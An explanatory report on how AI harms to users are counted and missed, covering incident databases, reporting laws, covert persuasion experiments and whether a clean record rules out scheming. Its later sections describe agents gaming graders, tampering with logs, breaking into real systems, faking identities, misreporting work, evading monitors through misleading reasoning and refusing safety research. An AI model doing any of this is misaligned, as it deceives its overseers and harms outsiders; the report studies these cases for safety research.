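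Critics had already accused laboratory research on scheming of relying on cherry-picked results, as Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reported. The CLTR study avoids the artificial experiments those critics disliked, but it depends even more on anecdotes.

CLTR has continued the count through its Loss of Control Observatory, which the UK government's AI Security Institute funds. According to Sina's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), the observatory recorded 306 incidents in July 2026, up from 158 in June, and 1,664 so far that year. The News International's *AI loss of control incidents hit record high* (2026) reported that most had caused no significant harm, but that a growing share showed more severe signs of deception.

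July's "record high" of 9.9 incidents a day was almost the same as the 10.0 a day in the last month of the original study. If the count had kept growing by 47% a month, July would have had nearly 2,000 incidents in total. Assuming the method stayed the same, reported incidents roughly halved by June and then returned to their earlier level.

News coverage may have contributed to the rebound by making readers quicker to post about their own agents. In July, OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Newport's *Has AI Gone Rogue?* describes similar later admissions by Anthropic and Meta.

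### What incident databases count

Anyone can submit a case to the AI Incident Database, which relies heavily on news reports. By September 2026, its page *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* had reached Incident 1697, about a former police officer who used a license-plate reader to track a woman he was seeing. Because the database includes cases like this, where a person misuses AI against someone else, its total is not a count of models acting against their users. It also contained only a small fraction of the incidents that Shaffer Shane and colleagues found, probably because few newspapers would cover an incident as small as one person's deleted folder.

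The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that groups news articles into incidents and uses AI to write the labels. OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* records the whole CLTR study, with its nearly 700 cases, as one incident. The monitor labeled 14 of 15 articles about the study as incidents and the other as a hazard, meaning something that could cause harm later.

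In August, the monitor logged the observatory's July figures as another incident. The AI-written explanation in OECD's *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026) lists injury to people through cyberattacks among the harms, which seems to contradict the report that most cases did no significant harm. One entry can therefore represent a single insult or hundreds of unrelated failures, and a rise in the total may mean only that journalists wrote more about AI.

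### What companies must report by law

Laws could produce better figures than news stories, because companies see cases that never become public. These are the main reporting duties:

| Law | What companies must report | When | Start of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | Within 15 days | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents, defined as in SB 53 | Within 72 hours | January 2027 |
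| California's SB 243 | How often a companion chatbot referred users to crisis services | Yearly | July 2027 |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health | Within 2 to 15 days | August 2025 |

SB 53 sets a very high threshold for critical safety incidents. Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four kinds of incident require actual harm, ranging from bodily injury to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Deceiving users doesn't count under this fourth category, no matter how many are deceived.

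About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the Hugging Face break-in, but a state emergency official told a hearing in August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. If that attack did not meet the threshold, an agent that deletes a customer's database would not either.

The public would learn little even from a reportable incident. Arnold and Llerena note that existing state laws require not much more than the date and a brief summary. Members of the public can also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, but SB 53 exempts the reports from public-records requests. The office's first anonymized summary isn't due until 2027, so there is no public count under the law yet.

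California may tighten its rules. In August, OpenAI asked the state to expand the law's safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*), and in November the governor released next steps toward mandatory safety standards.

SB 243 is more relevant to ordinary users, but it requires companies to count referrals to crisis services, and a referral usually means that the safeguard worked. The count would miss a chatbot that encouraged someone's suicidal plans and never mentioned a hotline, and it would fall if a company's model got worse at recognizing distress.

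The EU's definition comes closest to covering harm caused by a chatbot, because it includes deaths and serious harm to health that a model causes even indirectly. That could include a suicide that a chatbot encouraged, if the company accepted that its model had played a part. Everyday lies and flattery would still go unreported, and the reports go to regulators, not the public.

Developers evidently have many more cases than they publish. In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed six more incidents, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. That month, Parekh (2026), in *AI*, cited an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes. Many of these may have been trivial or happened during tests. The observatory wants companies to disclose serious incidents, but outsiders would also need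 to know how many tasks the companies checked to find them.

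## Harms to users that leave no trace in the record

Companies could disclose every incident they have found and still leave out harms that nobody can recognize from a transcript or log. A harm can go unnoticed in six main ways.

### Why a record can look clean

Sometimes a user never learns that an answer was wrong. Suppose a chatbot wrongly tells a bakery owner that she can't deduct the cost of a new oven from her taxes, and she pays too much. Someone reading the conversation would spot the mistake only if they knew the tax rules.

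Harm can also come after the chat has ended. For example, a chatbot might agree with a man that his medication is making him dull. He thanks it, stops taking the medication, and is in the hospital a month later. The transcript would end with his thanks and show no sign of the hospital stay.

Other harm builds up over many chats, none of which looks harmful on its own. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on chatbots and mental health, lists compulsive use, disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people as harms that can occur even when nobody writes anything overtly unsafe. Privacy rules limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts, so their rates for Claude can't include this kind of harm.

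An answer can mislead by leaving things out. If Dana asks which nearby mills sell flour and the chatbot omits the cheapest one, every sentence of its reply may still be true. It is also hard to tell a deliberately weaker answer from an honest failure.

Some biases appear only when someone compares different users' answers. CITP's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026) describes a test by Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy. Just before the 2026 midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states sent the same political questions from their own accounts, twice with ChatGPT's memory of past chats turned on and twice with it off. With memory on, the answers moved toward the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations, or about a tenth of a point on a seven-point scale. (A standard deviation measures how widely a set of scores typically varies.)

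ChatGPT recommended a candidate outright in only 2 of 576 answers about how to vote. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, so a Democrat and a Republican could each read their own answers and find nothing wrong. The effect is small, and CITP calls its analysis preliminary, but reading transcripts one at a time would not have revealed it.

### Conversations missing from the data

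Harm can also go unrecorded because the conversation was never in the data. OpenAI's misbehavior rates leave out business and API traffic, Anthropic's figures come mostly from consumers and its own staff, and Google has apparently published no comparable rates for Gemini. Some users also delete their chats or refuse to let companies study them.

The gap is even larger for open-weight models, because anyone can download one and run it on their own computer, and its developer then receives no record of what it wrote.

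Collecting more of the visible conversations doesn't show how often the missing ones go wrong. Suppose a developer can study only half its traffic and, with a perfect count, finds that one conversation in 10,000 goes wrong. If nothing goes wrong in the other half, the overall rate is one in 20,000. If the other half is ten times as bad, it is about one in 1,800.

### An experiment in covert persuasion

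A chatbot that quietly argues for one side could change people's minds without writing anything that a classifier would flag. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested this in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* by randomly assigning 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot built to argue covertly against each person's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

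| | Change in attitude, in standard deviations | Equivalent change on a two-option policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert arguments | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert effect is so small that it is hard to distinguish from zero. If the groups were equal in size, a simple comparison of two of them would have a margin of error of about ±0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier views would narrow that margin, but the true effect could still plausibly be zero or a few times larger than the estimate. In either case, it is far smaller than the effect of the open conversation.

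Nobody could have measured such a shift in opinion by reading transcripts. Over eight weeks, people also follow the news and talk to friends, so someone who came to agree with the chatbot might have done so anyway. It wouldn't help to compare users who often discussed the policy with those who rarely did, because the two groups probably differ in how much they care about it. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in these respects, so the chatbot is the only systematic difference between them. Investigators could find a slant by reading the chatbot's instructions if an operator had written it there, but not if the chatbot had acquired it in training.

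Velez and colleagues conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because those experiments put people into openly persuasive conversations that a real chatbot can't force on anyone. Tadepalli (2026) makes a similar point in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*. In a British study of nearly 20,000 conversations, AI moved people's views about five points more than champion debaters and professional canvassers did, yet Tadepalli sees no evidence of such persuasion outside experiments. This lack of evidence is a good argument against large effects but a much weaker one against an effect of one point, because nobody would trace such a small change in public opinion to a chatbot. Among a million users, a one-point effect would change 10,000 minds.

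There is also some evidence that models seldom persuade people without being instructed to. In a randomized test described in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), models persuaded people when instructed to argue for a side but had no measurable effect when they only provided information.

### Hidden advertising and bad advice

Covert steering can work much better when people are choosing a product than when they already hold a political opinion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book using either a search page or a chatbot. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. They then scored people on how well they could identify the promoted books, with zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

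| How the researchers promoted the sponsored books | People who chose one | Accuracy in identifying them |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listed them near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Same as the third, but with instructions to hide the persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

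Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but people still chose sponsored books about twice as often as by chance. Only 14.6% of that group reported any bias.

The researchers could measure the steering because they had chosen the sponsored books at random, so they knew that people would pick one about 20% of the time without steering. An ordinary shop's logs would show a customer asking for a thriller, getting an enthusiastic recommendation and taking it, just as they would if the recommendation were good.

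Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and after they learned which books the chatbot had promoted, the share who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. A shop would therefore receive few complaints about this kind of steering, even if it told customers about it.

User ratings can also fail to reveal harm. Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues gave advisory chatbots a hidden goal of steering people toward a worse option. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), this shifted preferences by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20 in emotional ones. In the emotional decisions, 86.5% of people called one of these chatbots helpful, compared with 87.2% for a neutral one.

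Misled users may prefer the model that misled them. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had models argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans. People whose model promoted a theory rated the model as more informative than did people whose model debunked one, and they came away trusting AI more. Later corrections reversed the change in belief, but users can be corrected only if someone knows they were misled.

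### What happened to users afterwards

Some researchers look for a chatbot's effects in its users' lives. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 625 regular ChatGPT users who agreed to give up AI assistants. The researchers randomly assigned about half to stop for two weeks and the rest, the control group, to stop for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites, and the researchers also checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

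Compared with the control group, people who stopped using AI for two weeks became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations, and met more people in person. Two weeks after they could use AI again, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 standard deviations. Yet most of them had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations they shared were about relationships or personal reflection. Some said they had asked relatives for recipes, or colleagues for ideas, instead of ChatGPT. If ChatGPT supplies a good recipe, the call to a relative that it replaced won't appear in the transcript.

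The evidence is only suggestive. Participants knew how long they had to stop, which may have influenced how lonely they said they felt. About 86% of the two-week group finished the study, compared with 74% of the control group. Zhao and colleagues also found no significant change in people's emotional state or general well-being.

A result like this also doesn't show that ChatGPT acted against anyone, since giving someone a good recipe is doing what they asked. A study of outcomes can find harm even when the model behaved well. To find out whether a model's behavior caused the harm, researchers would have to randomly assign people to versions that behave differently.

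*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted daily with an AI companion or played word games for 21 days. The trial found no overall effect of chatting on loneliness. This doesn't necessarily contradict the results above, because a simple comparison in a trial of that size has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations and could easily miss an effect of 0.10.

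Studies that only follow users over time are harder to interpret, because lonely people may simply use chatbots more. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), with 439 people in its follow-up survey, found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) summarizes a four-week trial in which the heaviest users ended up lonelier and more dependent on the chatbot. A trial has the same problem if participants decide for themselves how much to chat.

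Health records can reveal harm serious enough to need treatment. The Danish search of psychiatric records found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have made their illness worse. Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders as the most common problems. A request for a low-calorie meal plan looks ordinary in a transcript, but a doctor who knows the patient's weight might find it alarming.

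The 38 cases are probably an undercount. PsyPost reported that the researchers searched for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. They would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika and, like the Vanderbilt study, patients whose chatbot use nobody recorded. Professor Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the study's spokesperson, told Healthcare in Europe that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the rise in cases. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, notes that some patients mention using a chatbot but don't disclose what they told it.

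Ehud Reiter argues in *AI in Healthcare* (2026) that health providers' data are probably the best way to get representative figures on harm. These data represent patients well, but they leave out most people who lose money or friends because of a chatbot, since those people never become patients.

### What each addition would reveal

Developers and researchers could supplement ordinary records in several ways:

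| Addition | What it could reveal | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up surveys | Harm after the chat, if the user knows about it | People drop out, and researchers must link answers to chats |
| Holdout groups | Slow or slight effects, including those of omissions | Need many people, and miss faults that both versions share |
| Expert checks of random answers | Errors and omissions that the user can't recognize | Expensive, and experts must read private chats |
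| Donated chat histories | Harm that builds up over many chats | Donors may be unusual, and deleted chats are lost |
| The same questions sent from many accounts | Bias that depends on who is asking | Covers only the questions that researchers choose |
| Outside access to developers' data | Problems the developer didn't look for or publish | Covers only data that the developer kept |

Follow-up surveys are fairly cheap. Zhao and colleagues paid people $22.25 for completing all the surveys and $80 for staying off AI for two weeks, so paying all 625 participants cost at most about $40,000. Surveys can also show whether an effect lasts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the change in people's views after talking to GPT-4o remained a month later. But surveys don't help when people still believe a false answer.

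A holdout group is a random set of users who keep the old version of a product while others get the new one. Researchers would need about 13,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.034 standard deviations, or fewer if they adjusted for people's earlier views. At $22.25 per person, surveying both groups would cost outsiders about $600,000. A developer with a billion users could easily find enough people.

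Detecting rare harms requires far larger groups. To detect a rise in hospital admissions from one to two per 100,000 users, a study would need about 2.4 million people in each group. Someone would also have to link their accounts to their medical records, which many users would reasonably object to.

Holdout groups would be a good way to audit advertising. OpenAI has begun showing ads in ChatGPT and said it won't let them alter the chatbot's replies, according to AIhub's *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads* (2026). If OpenAI withheld ads from a random group of users, auditors could check whether ChatGPT's replies to the other users mentioned advertisers' products more often.

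Testing a suspected harm on people who haven't agreed to it is much harder to justify. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analyzes an experiment in which AI agents covertly tried to persuade Reddit users. The experiment ended after an ethical backlash. Salvi and colleagues' approach was more defensible because their participants had joined a study and learned about the sponsored books afterwards.

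Experts can catch bad advice that looks reasonable to the user. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) offered people two index funds, one strictly better than the other. When a chatbot promoted the worse fund, the share of people choosing the better one fell by almost 30 percentage points. A financial adviser who read the chat would spot the problem.

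Random checks are expensive, though. If an accountant charges $100 an hour and needs 15 minutes per answer, checking 3,000 answers would cost $75,000. Finding no errors that were serious would show only that the rate of such errors was probably below one in 1,000.

Experts can also watch conversations as they happen. In a study that Reiter describes, physicians monitored 100 patients' sessions with a medical chatbot and could stop any that seemed harmful. They stopped none, but in three sessions they corrected minor errors or added safety information. Such monitoring protects patients and produces data, but it would be far too expensive for everyday use.

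Donated chat histories let researchers follow one person for months, even across several companies' chatbots. They also contain information about people who never agreed to share it. Dana could donate her chats about the missing money, but her brother might object to strangers reading her accusations. In the Princeton audit, participants could hide any part of an answer before sharing it, which protected their privacy but could have removed evidence.

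Giving outside researchers access to a developer's data can reduce the developer's control over which questions get asked. But the outside teams that studied Claude in 2026 would also have needed a way to survey users to learn what happened to them after their chats.

### Gaps that would remain

None of these methods can measure how often privately run open-weight models harm people, because nobody knows how many conversations people have with them. Salvi and colleagues tested two open-weight models, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235b, alongside three closed ones, and found no significant differences in how well the five steered customers. A shop could download either open-weight model and give it the same instructions. Researchers could pose as customers of a shop they suspected, but they couldn't list every shop using such a model. Chats that nobody stored are also lost, except for what users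 remember.

Experiments measure average effects, so they usually can't show whether a particular person was harmed. If covert arguments change one mind in 100, there may be no way to tell which one. A user who accused her brother after talking to a chatbot could learn that it had made its users more suspicious of their relatives, but still not know whether she would have accused him anyway.

Effects that spread to everyone are hard to detect even by comparing group averages. People in a holdout group still work with chatbot users, read text written with a chatbot's help and hear opinions that came from one. If these indirect effects are large, both groups change and the difference between them understates the harm. Comparing users with people who have had no exposure would solve this, but such people are becoming scarce, and those who remain may differ from everyone else in many other ways.

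## What the absence of observed hidden agendas shows

No published case clearly shows a released model secretly pursuing a goal of its own against its users. Some researchers take this as strong evidence that current models have no such goals. How much it shows depends on what kind of agenda a model might have and how likely anyone was to notice it.

### The argument from a clean record

Garriga-Alonso, writing as agarriga, thinks the classic prediction that training a model hard to score well on imperfect measures would give it goals that people don't share has failed. Developers have since done much more of this training, and in his view the models have only got better at doing what their developers intend. They sometimes cheat on tasks, but less than he would have expected, and they admit it when asked.

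He also thinks that models lie in laboratory tests mainly because the tests contain hints that they should. In one experiment, a model acting as a stock trader, under pressure from its colleagues to make money, traded on inside information and then covered it up. It almost never did so when its instructions strongly discouraged such conduct, which suggests that it had been trying to please its managers.

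Garriga-Alonso responds to the objection that today's models behave well only because they are too weak to gain much by misbehaving. He argues that they are also too weak to hide plotting in their written reasoning, unless someone trains them to, and that nobody has seen them plot there to take over the world. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* adds that the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early Chinese reasoning model, showed no scheming in ordinary training. Its developers had not pressured that reasoning to look harmless, so such pressure can't explain why no scheming appeared.

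An AI lab employee made a similar case in a comment on Redwood Research's essay about misaligned models. The commenter said that current models don't subvert audits, quietly steer money to causes they like, or do other such things that had seemed plausible a few years earlier for models this capable. The commenter also complained of a double standard, arguing that people who took Bing's hostile chatbot as bad news about alignment should count the absence of this misconduct as good news.

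This complaint is fair. If finding a model with a hidden agenda would make us more worried, then looking and finding none should make us at least slightly less worried.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the Redwood essay, argues that current models are misaligned in a more ordinary way. His evidence comes mainly from giving Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 long, difficult tasks. For example, when he asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment and test some variations, it often skipped substantial parts without saying so in its report. When he asked whether it had followed all the instructions, it typically said at once that it hadn't. Redwood Research attributes this to habits that training rewarded, since a grader often can't tell good work from work that only looks good.

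Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that current models are scheming. But he disputes part of the lab employee's list, because he thinks some OpenAI models have tried fairly hard to work out how a grader would judge them.

But the clean record reassures him less, because he already expected it. In October 2024 he estimated about a 4% chance of scheming for an AI significantly more capable than Claude Mythos Preview, and he tentatively thinks he would have said about 2% for an AI at Mythos Preview's level. He expects the risk to grow as models get better at complex planning that they don't write down. The lab employee also thinks that more capable models may eventually scheme, but later than many people expected, which would leave time for AI to help with safety research.

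Another commenter questioned whether the record is reassuring at all, because developers have trained models mostly on short, self-contained tasks in which a long-term goal would have been useless. Models that spend months managing money or computers might develop different aims.

The two camps also disagree about what to do. One commenter argued that researchers should focus on measuring and monitoring, because there is currently little scheming to mitigate. Greenblatt replied that the evidence may never become clear. If models are scheming by the time AI can fully automate AI research, he guesses he would have only a 50% chance of seeing a "smoking gun".

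### What Bayes' rule says

Bayes' rule shows how far a clean record should lower someone's belief in a hidden agenda:

P(agenda | clean) = P(clean | agenda) × P(agenda) / [P(clean | agenda) × P(agenda) + P(clean | no agenda) × P(no agenda)].

Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief that a model has a hidden agenda, then learns that its record is clean. Ignoring false alarms, a model with no agenda is certain to have a clean record. If a model with an agenda would act on it impulsively and have only a 1% chance of a clean record, the belief falls to 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.9), or about 0.1%. If it would act patiently and have a 90% chance of a clean record, the belief falls to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.9), or about 9%.

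| Chance that an agenda would have stayed unseen | Belief after a clean record |
|---|---|
| 1% (impulsive) | 0.1% |
| 50% (Greenblatt's guess for future schemers) | 5.3% |
| 90% (patient) | 9.1% |
| 100% (no opportunity to act yet) | 10% |

The chance that a model's hidden agenda goes unseen depends on how many opportunities the model has had to act on it, how often it does so, and how often someone notices. Suppose an impulsive model acts on its agenda in one of every 100,000 conversations, and monitors catch one in ten of those acts. Each conversation then has a one-in-a-million chance of exposing the agenda. After 4.6 million conversations, the chance that nobody has caught the model is about 1%.

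A patient model with a hidden agenda acts only on opportunities that matter to that agenda. If it has had ten such opportunities, has a 10% chance of acting on each, and monitors catch 10% of those acts, the chance that nobody has caught it is 0.99^10, or about 90%. Another billion conversations about recipes and invoices wouldn't change that probability, because they would contain no such opportunities.

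Usage data can refute the idea that models often pursue their own aims clumsily, whatever the stakes. It can also count against some subtler agendas. For example, a model trying to stay in use could recommend methods that depend on it whenever a user asked how to keep records. Each recommendation might look sensible, but comparing the advice given to thousands of users could reveal a tilt toward those methods. An agenda that a model could act on only with rare access, such as control over its own monitoring, is much harder to refute this way.

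A clean record is stronger evidence against foolish scheming than against competent scheming. Greenblatt expected that if the more capable AI in his 4% estimate did scheme, there was a two-thirds chance it would do so foolishly and a one-third chance it would be fairly competent. If foolish schemers had a 1% chance of going undetected and competent ones a 90% chance, a clean record would cut the 4% to about 1.3%, and competent schemers would make up about 98% of the remaining risk.

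Some people have changed their minds by much more than that. Transformer reported that David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research funding agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. A change that large requires evidence that is roughly 8 to 19 times as likely if AI doesn't cause extinction as if it does. The absence of observed hidden agendas is evidence that strong only against agendas that had at most about a one-in-eight chance of staying unseen, though Dalrymple may well have had other evidence in mind.

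The absence of observed hidden agendas can be stronger or weaker evidence when a model is more capable. Such a model has more to gain by acting on a hidden agenda, so its good behavior is better evidence about its aims. But it is also better at hiding what it does, so misbehavior is more likely to go unobserved. We also can't assume that a record from weaker models applies to stronger ones, which may have been trained differently.

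### Why ordinary traffic adds to tests

Developers can create high-stakes opportunities in tests, but a model that recognizes a test may behave well only for that reason. Williams and colleagues measured how often this could happen with GPT-5.2:

| What they measured | ChatGPT traffic | Alignment tests |
|---|---|---|
| The model's reasoning mentioned that this might be an alignment test | 0.018% | 1.2% to 26.8% |
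| The model's reasoning considered how others would oversee or grade it | 0.12% | 62% to 76% |
| A separate copy of GPT-5.2, when asked, identified the transcript as a test | 5.4% | Almost 100% |

The 26.8% comes from tests for scheming, and the 1.2% from tests for reward hacking. Such thoughts also seemed to affect the model's decisions more often in both kinds of test than in simulated traffic.

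Suppose a model would behave well whenever it recognized a test, even if it had a hidden agenda. Someone who thought there was a 10% chance of such an agenda should still think so after the model passes any number of tests it recognizes. In ordinary traffic, the model would usually take its users for real people, so good behavior there would be evidence about its aims.

The 0.018% figure is based only on what GPT-5.2 wrote. The separate copy identified nearly all the scheming tests when asked, but GPT-5.2's own reasoning mentioned a test in only about a quarter of them, so it may often recognize a test without mentioning it. The separate copy's 5.4% figure is more reassuring because it suggests that most ordinary conversations don't look like tests. Many of the exceptions involved users informally testing the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

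Even so, a model that believes its user is real may still expect the developer to be watching, so a cautious model could hide an agenda in ordinary traffic too. GPT-5.2 is also an old model now. If newer models suspect a test more often in ordinary conversations, ordinary traffic will lose some of its advantage.

Ordinary traffic also contains few of the opportunities that a model with a hidden agenda might wait for. Working on Dana's invoices gives a model no chance to copy itself, disable its monitoring or weaken AI safety research. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues created such an opportunity by having four frontier models work as coding assistants inside an AI lab. They found no confirmed sabotage of safety research, though two Claude models often refused to help with the research. This result covers the high-stakes case that chats leave out, but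 it comes from a test rather than real-world use.

Real work by agents inside AI companies comes closest to combining both advantages. Anthropic's reports on this work describe no long-term strategic deception, but models there have had this kind of access for only a short time.

### The incidents of July 2026

In July 2026, models did take harmful opportunities against real outsiders, though only during cybersecurity tests.

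In one test, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe what they learned from a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI was running in separate environments, had been communicating on an unauthorized message board. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring system accept their cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

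In the other, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked models to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Claude Mythos 5 instead submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless when challenged, and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in 9 of 43 runs.

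These rates don't apply to ordinary use. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking, and some of its prompts contained mistakes. The victims also weren't the models' users, so the incidents don't belong in a count of models acting against users. But Mythos 5 ignored limits the testers had set, and OpenAI's agents tried to deceive the company running them, so agents like these might also override a customer.

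The incidents are weak evidence of hidden agendas, because the models seem to have been pursuing the tasks or scores they were given. "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to recklessness and motivated reasoning, in which a model convinces itself that what it wants to do is acceptable. Anthropic suspects that flawed training tasks, which reward cheating, were partly responsible. To test this, it trained a model on 80 such tasks. In simulations, that model tried to break out of its environment and attack other systems, while Anthropic's released models did not go nearly as far.

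If eagerness to complete a task makes a model as likely to fake identities and alter logs as a hidden agenda would, then seeing this conduct shouldn't change anyone's belief in a hidden agenda. But it should change what people infer from a clean record, because models willing to do these things already have some of the skills that a hidden agenda would need. OpenAI's agents also set up their message board again after the company deleted it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the research group Apollo, pointed out that similar conduct has appeared at several developers that have a strong commercial interest in preventing it.

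The incidents also show how much a model's record depends on what it has had the opportunity to do. Mythos 5 seldom got around restrictions when Anthropic's staff used it. That rate isn't directly comparable with AISI's 9 in 43, but the gap is so wide that the difference in setting probably explains much of it. Watching the model do ordinary office work for months would have given little warning of what it did to the maintainer.

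Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts, most of them from tests and training, for similar break-ins by its models. It found four incidents, all in cybersecurity tests by one outside partner, and nothing else as severe. Anthropic began by looking for signs of internet access, so the search is decent evidence that other break-ins are rare, but it provides very little evidence about agendas that don't involve the internet.

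### How much depends on readable reasoning

Garriga-Alonso's reply to the objection about weakness works only if models write down their plans. If a patient model had to plot in its chain of thought, and someone was reading it, a hidden agenda might have only a 5% chance of going unseen. Observing no agenda would then reduce a 10% belief that the model has one to about 0.6%. If the model can plot without writing anything down, the chance of going unseen could still be 90%, and the belief would fall only to about 9%.

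Models still write incriminating things. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation and found Mythos 5 discussing how to disguise malicious code. But its reasoning often gave a false picture of what it was doing. For instance, it inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent in the exercise because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such files.

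A monitor that takes this kind of reasoning at face value may flag nothing. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in an earlier incident for this reason. In other cases, the reasoning contained nothing for a monitor to flag. Across the models that attacked in the replays, only 11% to 57% of attacks included any explicit thought about harming real people or systems.

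Asking the model directly didn't solve the problem either. The researchers edited the notes Mythos 5 used to continue its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information that pointed to a real maintainer. The more they added, the more often it said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. With all 16 in place, it still attacked in every trial. The attacks fell to 3 of 25 trials only when the notes also told it not to attack. So a model's honest answer to a question about its conduct may not predict what it does during a long task.

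Garriga-Alonso made an exception for models trained to hide their reasoning, which developers can do by accident. In August, Anthropic disclosed that some of its training runs had mistakenly rewarded or penalized the chain of thought. The company tries to avoid this because it could teach a model to conceal its thinking, and it has since added technical safeguards. GPT-6 Astra's greater control over its own reasoning raises the same concern about concealment.

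Greenblatt thinks that before AI makes human work obsolete, models will probably do much of their reasoning in internal numbers that people can't read, rather than in words. He now considers this less likely to happen before AI can fully automate AI research, because ordinary language models have advanced faster than he expected. If it does happen, people will no longer be able to check a model's reasoning for plotting, and a clean record will be much weaker evidence against a hidden agenda that the model is waiting to act on.
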